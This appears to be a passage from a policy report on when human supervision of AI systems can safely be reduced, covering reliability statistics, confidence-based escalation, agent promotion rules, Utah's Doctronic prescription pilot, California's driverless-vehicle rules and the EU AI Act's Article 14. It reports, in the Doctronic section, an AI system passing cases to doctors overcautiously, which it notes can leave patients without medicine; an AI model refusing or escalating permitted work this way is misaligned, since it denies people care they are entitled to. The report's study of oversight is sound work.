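Finding and repairing faults does not solve the problem, because reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 to 74,364. The estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054.

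They also examined whether other evidence could fill the gap. A developer with a good track record deserves some trust, but if all eight of its earlier products met the requirement, the same kind of reasoning gives the ninth only a 90% chance of doing so. Mathematical proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the program, which may differ from what happens in use. Combining several kinds of evidence helps a little, but far less than the several orders of magnitude required.

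Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines did this by never assuming that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safeguards. The spending limits and advance approvals described earlier can play a similar role for AI agents. If an agent cannot make a payment above $5,000, its owner can stop requiring approval for smaller payments after a few thousand error-free ones, without having to show that a million-dollar mistake is nearly impossible.

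### Letting the system choose what people check

Supervision does not have to shrink equally for every case. In selective escalation, the system completes its work and gives a confidence figure, and a person checks only the cases where the figure falls below a threshold. The accuracy of the whole arrangement is then:

accuracy = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share escalated × reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases

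*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. Each audit was a question about a patient's record, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard, and choose among yes, no and two kinds of "indeterminate".

The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. The arrangement passed if the 95% lower confidence limit on its accuracy was at least 76%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review.

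| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, first half of the cases | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| 95% lower limit | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still passes | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to when it was wrong than GPT-5.4's, but accuracy may also have affected the test results. In the second half of the cases, GPT-5.4 got 69.3% right and Sonnet 5 got 75.2%, calculated from the paper's breakdown. A score from 375 cases can easily move by a few points by chance.

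No clinician reviewed any of the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, and stated that their results depend on this. The paper's figures imply that the agents' answers were right in about 55% of the escalated cases, so reviewers would have to correct about 77% of the wrong answers, without changing any right ones, to reach 90%. The arrangement would still pass if reviewers corrected about 56% of the wrong answers with GPT-5.4, or about 28% with Sonnet 5. The testers who approved commands in Anthropic's experiment caught 14%. Their task was different, and a clinician who knows that a case is doubtful should do better, but a reviewer who accepted all the agent's answers would correct no errors.

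The researchers also repeated the procedure for reviewers who get only 80% right. GPT-5.4 then had to send 68.8% of its cases to a person, and Sonnet 5 had to send 41.6%. Nine of the 16 systems could pass only if people reviewed everything. Less accurate reviewers therefore have to review more cases, and the larger workload could make them less accurate still. If reviewers get 90% right and the agent does worse on the cases it keeps, no threshold can raise overall accuracy above 90%.

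Escalation also leaves confident mistakes unchecked. In the second half of the cases, Sonnet 5 made about 93 errors and sent about 50 of them to a person, along with 61 correct answers. The other 43 were among the 264 answers accepted without review, so 16% of those were wrong. A 76% target may suit a first screening of records, but it would be far too low for decisions about treatment. Reviewers would still need to check a random sample of accepted answers.

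The study also shows that choosing and testing a threshold on the same evidence can be misleading. A threshold that only just meets the target on the first half of the cases may have done so by luck, so Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that beat the target by five percentage points. Across a range of targets, 95% of these arrangements passed on the new cases, compared with 46% without the margin. If an arrangement fails, they require fresh cases for the next attempt, because adjusting the threshold until it passes on the same cases would be another form of repeated checking.

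### Which cases count towards the record

A long record without failures can still contain little evidence about each type of task. Suppose an agent completes 1,250 office tasks without a failure, 50 from each of 25 types. The upper limit on its failure rate is 0.24% overall but 6% for each type. If one type had instead accounted for only 12 of the tasks, its failure rate could still be as high as 22%. The overall limit is a good guide only if the mix of tasks stays the same, so the record offers little reassurance if users begin to give the agent mostly the rare type.

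Related cases also provide less evidence than independent ones. Chatrath and colleagues require the unit of counting to match the claim, so five attempts at one task count as one task, and several cases from one patient are grouped together. If 1,250 prescription renewals come from 250 patients, and an error for one patient tends to recur at each renewal, the upper limit on the error rate may be closer to 1.2% than to 0.24%.

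An update can add new faults, so earlier cases may not count in full as evidence of reliability afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit on how much worse a bad repair could make a system. People need to see a program run for a long time after a repair to be confident that it is even as reliable as it was before the last failure.

Discarding the whole record after every change would be wasteful, though. Chatrath and colleagues recommend matching the response to the change:

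- If only the target or the assumed quality of review changes, the existing results can be recalculated.
- If the definition of a correct answer changes, people can mark the saved work again, provided the records contain everything the new definition needs.
- If the model, its tools or the mix of cases changes, the agent has to do the tests again.

A company can also run the new version on old cases with known answers before release. If it makes no errors on 1,250 of them, that is good evidence that the update has not made it worse at familiar work. The old cases cannot show how the new version handles new kinds of situations, and they are not a useful test if engineers used them to develop the update.

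Frequent updates limit how low a failure rate a company can demonstrate from live use. If an agent handles 1,000 cases a month and its developer replaces the model every month, even a version with no failures that month can only be shown, with 95% confidence, to have a failure rate below about 0.3%. To show a rate of at most one failure in 10,000 cases, the company would need 30,000 cases without a failure on one version, which would take two and a half years without an update.

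### A rule for promotion and demotion

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a rule for moving an agent between levels of supervision. They apply it separately to each skill, so an agent could answer billing questions alone while a person still approves its refunds. The agent starts by observing, then produces drafts that a person reviews in full, first in isolation and later for real use. At the top level it acts alone, and people step in only for exceptions.

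The rule depends on the correction rate, the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. Windows do not overlap, so no output counts twice. An agent moves up a level in a skill only if:

1. Its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The rate is at or below a fixed ceiling.
3. Enough outputs pass an automatic quality check, if a validated one exists.
4. A person authorises the move.

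An agent is demoted automatically, with no authorisation needed, when its correction rate rises above a second, higher threshold or when incoming work looks too unlike what it has handled before. To move back up, it must meet all the conditions again.

In this invented example, an agent answers suppliers' questions about invoices. Each window contains 200 checked replies, the ceiling for promotion is 2%, and the threshold for demotion is 4%. At first a person approves every reply. Once the agent acts alone, staff check a random tenth of its replies afterwards. The company adds its own rule that comparisons start afresh after an update.

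| Window | Supervision | Corrections | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval | 18 | 9.0% | No change |
| 2 | Approval | 11 | 5.5% | No change |
| 3 | Approval | 7 | 3.5% | No change |
| 4 | Approval | 3 | 1.5% | Below window 1 and under 2%; 96% pass the quality check, against a required 95%; manager authorises promotion |
| 5 | Random checks | 4 | 2.0% | No change |
| 6 | Random checks | 11 | 5.5% | Over 4%; automatic demotion |
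| 7 | Approval, after an update | 8 | 4.0% | New comparison starts |
| 8 | Approval | 5 | 2.5% | No change |
| 9 | Approval | 3 | 1.5% | Under 2%, but no window three earlier on this version |
| 10 | Approval | 2 | 1.0% | Below window 7 and under 2%; manager may authorise promotion if the quality check is passed |

Without the company's extra condition, the agent could have moved up in window 9, because its rate was lower than in window 6. But the agent in window 9 was a different version from the one in window 6.

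The example also shows that random checks can be slow to detect a problem. Staff check one reply in ten, so the agent sends 2,000 replies in a window. At an error rate of 5.5%, about 110 suppliers receive a faulty reply in window 6 before the agent is demoted. Larger samples or smaller windows would detect the problem sooner, but smaller windows would also cause more false alarms.

A window of 200 replies is small enough for chance to affect the result. Three corrections in 200 replies are consistent with a true rate of almost 4%, nearly twice the 2% ceiling. An agent with a true correction rate of 4% would have four or fewer corrections in about one window in ten, so over ten windows it would have roughly a two-in-three chance of meeting the ceiling at least once. The company could require two good windows in a row, or apply the ceiling to the upper confidence limit instead of the measured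 rate. With three corrections, the second option would require about 390 replies.

If an agent's correction rate must improve before it can move up, an agent with no corrections in any window could never do so, because its rate cannot fall below zero, while one that improved from 9% to 1.5% could. A company could waive this requirement when the rate has been under the ceiling for several windows.

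Weber and Taneja give no results for the promotion rule. In their pilot, which used 40 to 60 prompts in each test, one AI model scored another's answers. The pilot shows that the software can measure quality and switch methods when quality drops, but not that agents promoted under the rule stay reliable.

### What supervision hides

The correction rate depends on how many errors the reviewers catch as well as how many the agent makes. In the example, it fell from 9% to 1.5% over the first four windows. An agent that made errors in 9% of its replies throughout would produce the same figures if the reviewers caught every error in the first window but only 17% in the fourth. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and recommend occasionally planting errors to find out.

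The company can then use the catch rate for planted errors, c, to adjust the rule of three:

upper limit ≈ 3 / (c × n)

With 250 cases and no recorded failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.2% if reviewers catch every failure and 2.4% if they catch half. At the 14% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, it is almost 9%, and the company would need about 1,800 cases with no recorded failures to support a claim of 1.2%. The uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest because the company has only an estimate of the catch rate.

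Good supervisors can also hide a system's errors by preventing the harm, as the Therac-20's interlocks did. Suppose a test car covers 50,000 miles without a crash, during which safety drivers intervene 40 times. Engineers reconstruct each intervention and find that the car would have crashed in two of them. Counting those two crashes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the car's crash rate is one every 7,900 miles, compared with one every 16,700 if they are ignored. Kalra and Paddock note that developers do analyse what a car would have done without the intervention. This analysis requires a log of the interventions, and it depends on a simulation that may be wrong.

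Office software needs the same kind of log. If a reviewer rewrites an agent's letter and sends it without recording the change, the company's records may count the letter as a success. The log should keep the agent's original version, the reviewer's change and the reason for it, so that a corrected bank account number is counted as a failure and a change of tone is not.

Even a complete log may not predict how the agent will perform alone. When someone corrects an agent's third step, the fourth starts from a better position than the agent would have reached alone. Chatrath and colleagues could test many thresholds on saved results because people reviewed only finished work. They note that if people intervene partway, the later steps change, and researchers have to run the agent again under each form of supervision. People may also give an agent easier work while they are watching it and harder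 work once they trust it.

The most direct test is to remove approval from some cases first. The invoice company could let the agent send a random 5% of its replies without approval and have staff check all of them the next day, as carefully as they check the rest. If errors are as rare in this group as in the drafts that staff approve, the supervised record is probably a fair guide to how the agent performs without approval. This works only where people can correct a mistake afterwards. For a payment or a prescription, a company could have the agent complete the whole task without intervention in an isolated copy of the system, then compare the result with what a person did.

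## Staged release in medicine, on roads and in law

Utah, California and the European Union all have rules for supervising AI systems. Utah and California let companies reduce supervision in stages, while the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee a high-risk system for as long as it is in use. The rules also differ in how much evidence a company needs before it can reduce human supervision.

### Three phases in Utah

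Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or its label, and answers a chatbot's questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

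State law normally reserves these decisions for licensed professionals. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, the state stopped enforcing some of its licensing rules against this one service. The arrangement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and patients can still sue the company. The service opened in January 2026. The agreement divides it into three phases:

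1. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals to the pharmacy itself, and doctors review every one afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses the cases passed to doctors every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and a state spokesperson gave the same count. But Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives 250 patients in all. The signed agreement supports Stanford's figure because it specifies a number of patients, with no separate number for each class. The Office's director can amend the terms in writing,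 so the state could have adopted the stricter per-class count later.

Accounts of the later phases conflict as well. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fortune that the company would check a random 10% of cases after the first 250, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes a 10% sample in the second phase. Under the agreement, doctors review every case in the second phase, and sampling starts only in the third. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the same order as the agreement.

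The list of permitted drugs has at least nine classes, so checking 250 cases in each would take at least 2,250 checks before the system could act alone on all of them. By the rule of three, 250 cases without a failure in one class would rule out a failure rate above 1.2% there. If 250 patients with one renewal each were instead spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28 cases, and even with no failures its failure rate could be as high as 10%.

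The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase but sets no pass marks, such as a minimum for how often doctors must agree with the system. The state has said that the system must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase. In the first phase, the company measures how often the system approves a request, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and the third adds patient satisfaction and speed. A high approval rate is not a sign of safety, because a careless system would approve more requests than a careful one.

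The agreement also has no fixed trigger for returning to an earlier phase and no rule for restarting the count after an update. The state can respond to a problem by changing the company's procedures or ending the pilot at any time, but it would have to decide case by case what counts as a problem.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first phase. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before deciding on the rest. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests.

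| | System recommended renewal | System passed the case to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 720 | 280 |
| Reviewing doctor agreed | 655 | 193 |
| Reviewing doctor disagreed | 65 wanted more information | 87 judged the system overcautious |

A second doctor then looked at the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and usually thought the renewal could go ahead. Counting those cases, 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one doctor. In about 22 of every 1,000 requests, a renewal was recommended but neither doctor approved it.

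The 97% figure could not have been lower than the 91%, because only the disputed cases got a second reading. If a second doctor had also read the 655 renewals that the first approved and queried 5% of them, both doctors would have been satisfied with only 622 of the 720, or 86%.

Utah told its medical board that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other, according to the state's *Healthcare AI* slides. That is a reasonable standard for judgements on which competent doctors differ, but the doctors judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a recent kidney diagnosis, two doctors could agree with the system and still be wrong.

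The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic, which benefits commercially from high agreement. There is no sign that they were lenient, and they queried one renewal in eleven. But nobody has published a catch rate for them, so the results don't show how many unsuitable renewals they would have let through. The sample was also small, according to Fierce Healthcare. If it included 250 recommended renewals, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 94%, given chance variation. The state has started an independent review of the data.

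Overcaution can also do harm, because a patient whose renewal the system wrongly refuses may run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it is in no hurry to reduce it. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. If it approved every renewal on which doctors thought it overcautious, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. But about one in nine approved renewals would then be of a kind that the old version never recommended, so the record of agreement would provide little evidence about them.

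About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The company rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, which the state thinks are unlikely to harm ordinary users. Because a doctor approved every renewal, the lack of reported serious incidents is evidence about the system and its reviewers together. The state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

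### The call to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after patients could use it. In their view, renewing a prescription is a clinical decision. The doctor reconsiders the dose, looks for side effects and new interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Without this review, they warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

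The state refused the next day. It argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed doctor reviewed every renewal, and it pointed to its monthly reports from the company and its power to change or cancel the pilot. It also invited the board to examine the data. If the doctors review carefully, this is a fair answer about the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's objection to the later phases, in which no doctor would see a renewal before the patient received it.

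Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made a stronger case in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) by comparing the pilot with ordinary practice. It pointed out that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. In most states, including Utah, pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill based on a patient's dispensing history. Requiring Doctronic to see the patient's full medical record would hold it to a higher standard than some of these routes.

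The Office also conceded that this comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them, while a chatbot can do neither. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected but not their laboratory results, blood pressure or recent diagnoses. This information matters most for long-term illness, the pilot's main target. The Office still recommended encouraging patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, rather than requiring either. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary-care provider, and a requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot might help most.

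The memorandum also proposed changes to the drugs and the terms of service:

- Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.
- Patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would go to a doctor.
- Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a recent blood test.
- Doctronic would delete a statement that it could not be held liable for malpractice, and would no longer apply its damages cap, the greater of $200 or six months of fees, to renewals in the pilot.

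The proposals about drugs followed criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, who had reviewed the list. A high agreement rate could not have revealed these risks if few patients had asked for flecainide, or if the reviewing doctors lacked the blood test results that would have worried them.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticised the pilot's design in JAMA Health Forum in March. She argued that the evidence before launch was limited, that responsibility for errors was unclear, and that no one planned to evaluate the pilot independently or publish the company's own findings. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to a system after approval without the same scrutiny. Renewals let doctors call patients in for preventive care, and automation could remove that opportunity.

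The evidence submitted before launch supports her first point. Doctronic had compared its system with clinicians in 500 online urgent-care consultations, in a study co-written by both of its founders. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and the leading diagnoses in 81%. Fortune reported the 99.2% as the rate at which the system matches clinicians' decisions. But choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood-pressure drug. In the pilot, doctors agreed with only 91% of the system's renewals.

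The state has partly answered Mello's criticism about publication and evaluation. The Utah Department of Commerce promised at launch, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), to share findings publicly. The state has since published the five-month results and started the independent review. It also lists Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

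In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the pilot, and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

### Pilots with pass marks

The company's expectation was premature. The Hungarian news article *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026) reported in October that doctors still had to approve every Doctronic renewal. This is weak evidence, because the article may repeat older reports, but no stronger source shows that the pilot has entered its second phase.

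On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more clinical pilots. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor physiotherapy, and Nolla Health will prescribe creams and gels for mild to moderate acne, including to patients who have never used them. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that outside organisations will now assess whether products meet the state's evidence standards, though the state will still make the final decision. A working group of the medical board helps review applications. One of its members stressed that this was not a blanket approval of AI pilots.

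The Nolla agreement sets the pass marks that the Doctronic agreement lacks. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the AI must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", cases in which the patient is not eligible for the drug. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors review prescriptions before they are issued for the first 100 patients, review them weekly afterwards for the next 400, and then check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews.

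Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would not meet Nolla's threshold, but the 97% rate that includes second opinions would. A threshold therefore also needs a rule for what counts as agreement, especially because two doctors review each prescription in Nolla's first phase.

The first phase is too short to test either condition thoroughly. A system that agreed with doctors only 91% of the time in the long run would have about a 10% chance of reaching 95% over 100 patients, and under a 1% chance over the next 400. The hard-stop condition is weaker than it sounds, because only ineligible patients can test it. If 10 of the first 100 patients were ineligible, a system that misses one hard stop in ten would have a 35% chance of catching all 10. The state could make the test stricter by adding fictional patients who should not receive the drug.

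### California's mileage thresholds

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. The rules allow companies to test heavy self-driving trucks on the state's roads, which California had previously prohibited. A company needs a permit for each of three successive stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, in which it can offer the vehicles for public use. Before moving to the next stage, it must drive at least 50,000 test miles with cars or 500,000 with heavy trucks.

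At an average of 25 mph, a hundred cars could drive 50,000 miles in 20 hours, and a hundred trucks could drive 500,000 miles in a little over eight days. Companies will normally take much longer, but the mileage thresholds don't require them to. A company that finished in one dry week would have no test data from fog or heavy rain.

The thresholds are high enough to measure frequent problems. If a safety driver has to take over once every 1,000 miles on average, 50,000 miles of testing should produce about 50 takeovers. From that many takeovers, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 760 to 1,350 miles, which is precise enough to tell whether a new software version is twice as good as the last one. Testing can also expose obvious faults, such as a car that regularly stops in junctions.

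Serious harm is too rare to measure reliably in 50,000 miles. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 in 50,000 miles. A car with ten times that rate would still have a 15% chance of completing the stage without an injury crash. Even the 500,000-mile threshold for trucks is far too short to measure deaths. A vehicle with a hundred times the average US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used would have a 58% chance of driving that distance without killing anyone.

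Cars that have met a mileage threshold can still have dangerous faults, as Cruise's did. When one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company already had a deployment permit and its cars had driven more than a million miles without a driver. The crash exposed a software fault that only an unusual sequence of events could trigger. About three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

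The new rules require companies to log a minimum mileage and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. A safety case can use simulations to show how the car responds to dangers too rare to meet on the road, such as a child running out from behind a bus. It can also explain what happens when a sensor fails.

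A safety case depends on its assumptions, and the company that wants the permit writes it. The maker of the Therac-25 also had a safety analysis, which left out programming errors. The DMV's reviewers therefore need to ask what evidence would show that an argument was wrong, and whether the company has looked for it. Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about how much other evidence can add to testing also apply to safety cases.

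The rules also cover people who supervise vehicles remotely. They distinguish remote drivers, who control the vehicle, from remote assistants, who give its software information or advice, and set training and qualification requirements for both. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, which could help firefighters who find a robotaxi blocking a street. But a prompt answer does not guarantee that someone can move the car, and in a power cut like San Francisco's in December 2025, staff would have to deal with many cars at once.

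California can respond to problems with driverless cars without taking them all off the road. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, where it operates or the conditions it drives in, and it can also suspend or revoke a permit. Police can send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These powers make it practical to act early on a warning sign, because a regulator that could only order a full suspension may wait for overwhelming evidence.

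### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act does not move systems through stages. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Apart from the power to stop the system and to disregard or reverse its output, the person overseeing it must be able to:

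- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation.

The law does not require someone to approve every decision. A bank could meet it by having staff review borderline loan applications and monitor the rest, if that is proportionate to the risk. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate.

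Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, a concept from psychology, in the text of a law. The duty falls mainly on the provider, who must enable the person overseeing the system to remain aware of the bias. But many of the bias's causes lie in how the deployer, the organisation using the system, arranges the work. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier conclude that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes.

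Suppose a provider sells software that ranks job applicants, and includes training material and a clear warning about over-reliance. An employer gives one recruiter 400 applications a day, and the recruiter accepts nearly every ranking because there is no time to check them. The provider has made the recruiter aware of this risk, and the employer may have assigned someone with the right training and formal authority, as Article 26 requires, but the applicants still have little protection from a wrong ranking.

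Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that the awareness requirement will be easy to enforce. An inspector can check whether a warning exists, but not whether a recruiter had it in mind when making a particular decision. To show that bias affected one decision, an applicant might have to prove both that the decision was wrong and that the recruiter would have decided differently without the software. Because instructions do not prevent the bias, a recruiter could also be fully aware of it and still accept too many bad rankings.

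They therefore question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. They also propose that harmonised standards, the technical standards companies can follow to show that they comply with EU law, refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. A standard could, for example, make providers measure how often typical users reject wrong outputs and publish the rate. Inspectors could check this much more easily than whether users are aware of the bias.

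Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that the EU adopted that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. A system on the market before its date will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities have their own deadline. The exemption gives providers a reason to release systems before the deadline. If the argument for early supervision is right, these systems will most need supervision when they are newly released.

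### How the rules compare

| | Utah (Doctronic) | California | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Doctors who work for the company; the state has started an independent review | Safety drivers, then remote staff; the DMV examines permit applications | People assigned by the organisation that uses the system |
| What triggers the next stage | 250 patients, then 1,000 more, plus benchmarks without pass marks | 50,000 miles for cars or 500,000 for heavy trucks, a safety case and a new permit | No stages: oversight continues throughout use |
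| What sends the system back | The state can change or cancel the pilot; no fixed trigger | The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit | No earlier stage; the user must suspend a system that poses a risk, and the provider must correct, withdraw or recall one that breaks the rules |
| Who publishes the results | The company reports monthly to the state, which has published summaries | The DMV publishes crash reports | No regular publication of how well oversight works; providers report serious incidents to the authorities |

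Utah and California require a minimum amount of experience before a system can advance, but neither sets a failure level that automatically moves it back, so a regulator has to notice the problem, decide that it is serious and accept responsibility for acting. Under Weber and Taneja's rule for software agents, a person must authorise promotion, but demotion is automatic. Utah could apply the same rule to Doctronic by returning it to review before renewals are issued whenever doctors reject more than a set share of sampled renewals.

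The EU rules avoid the risk of removing supervision too early, but they may require human supervisors long after those supervisors have stopped catching errors. The proportionality rule gives companies some freedom to change the form of oversight as evidence accumulates, but Article 14 does not specify what evidence would justify a change.

Public reporting is weak in all three fields. Press accounts give Utah's percentages but not the number of renewals behind each one. California publishes crashes, but calculating a crash rate also requires the miles driven. In Europe, job applicants usually won't be able to find out how often the recruiters who oversee a ranking system disagree with it.

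### Whether oversight rules excuse faulty systems

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green objects to relying on such rules at all. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice and often override good advice. As a result, he argues, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, since a person appears to be in charge.

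On this view, human oversight can be worse than no oversight. An agency might reject an algorithm if it had to defend it on its merits, but it may not ask how often the algorithm is wrong if it can point to an official with the power to overrule it. When the algorithm makes an error, the vendor can blame the official for missing it, and the agency can blame the vendor for making it. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to put that justification to public review before adopting the algorithm.

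Utah's reply to its medical board fits the pattern Green describes. The state said the pilot was safe because doctors reviewed every renewal, but it had published no evidence about how many unsuitable renewals those doctors would catch. The board learned of the pilot after it began, so the public review Green wants did not take place.

Later events partly offset Green's objection. Doctors checked renewals in the first phase, so critics had months to examine the drug list, the liability terms and the lack of medical records before any renewal went out unchecked. The state acted on several of their points, and Nolla met the medical board before its pilot was approved. Supervision gave institutions time to correct a weak design, even if the reviewing doctors caught few errors themselves. This helps only if someone outside the company uses the time, and consulting the board first would have been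 easier.

Defenders of oversight can also point out that people are sometimes good reviewers. The pairs of experts who read mammograms in English breast screening caught about four in five cancers, with plenty of time and no other task to distract them. That is a reason to require good conditions for review. It is also compatible with Green's proposal, under which agencies could still use human review but would first have to show that the particular form of it works.

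Besides human oversight, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test for accuracy, keep records and correct faults, so a warning about automation bias does not excuse an inaccurate system. But the Act leaves much of the checking to providers, and most high-risk systems outside biometrics need no outside assessment before sale. The provider of a recruitment tool can therefore judge for itself that the software is accurate enough and that people can oversee it.

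Removing oversight requirements without replacing them would leave people affected by a bad decision with even less protection. A job applicant can ask a recruiter to look again, and a patient in Utah can ask for a doctor at any point. These rights let people point out errors that a reviewer has missed. But they help only those who realise that something is wrong, and a patient who has never heard of a dangerous drug interaction has no reason to ask.
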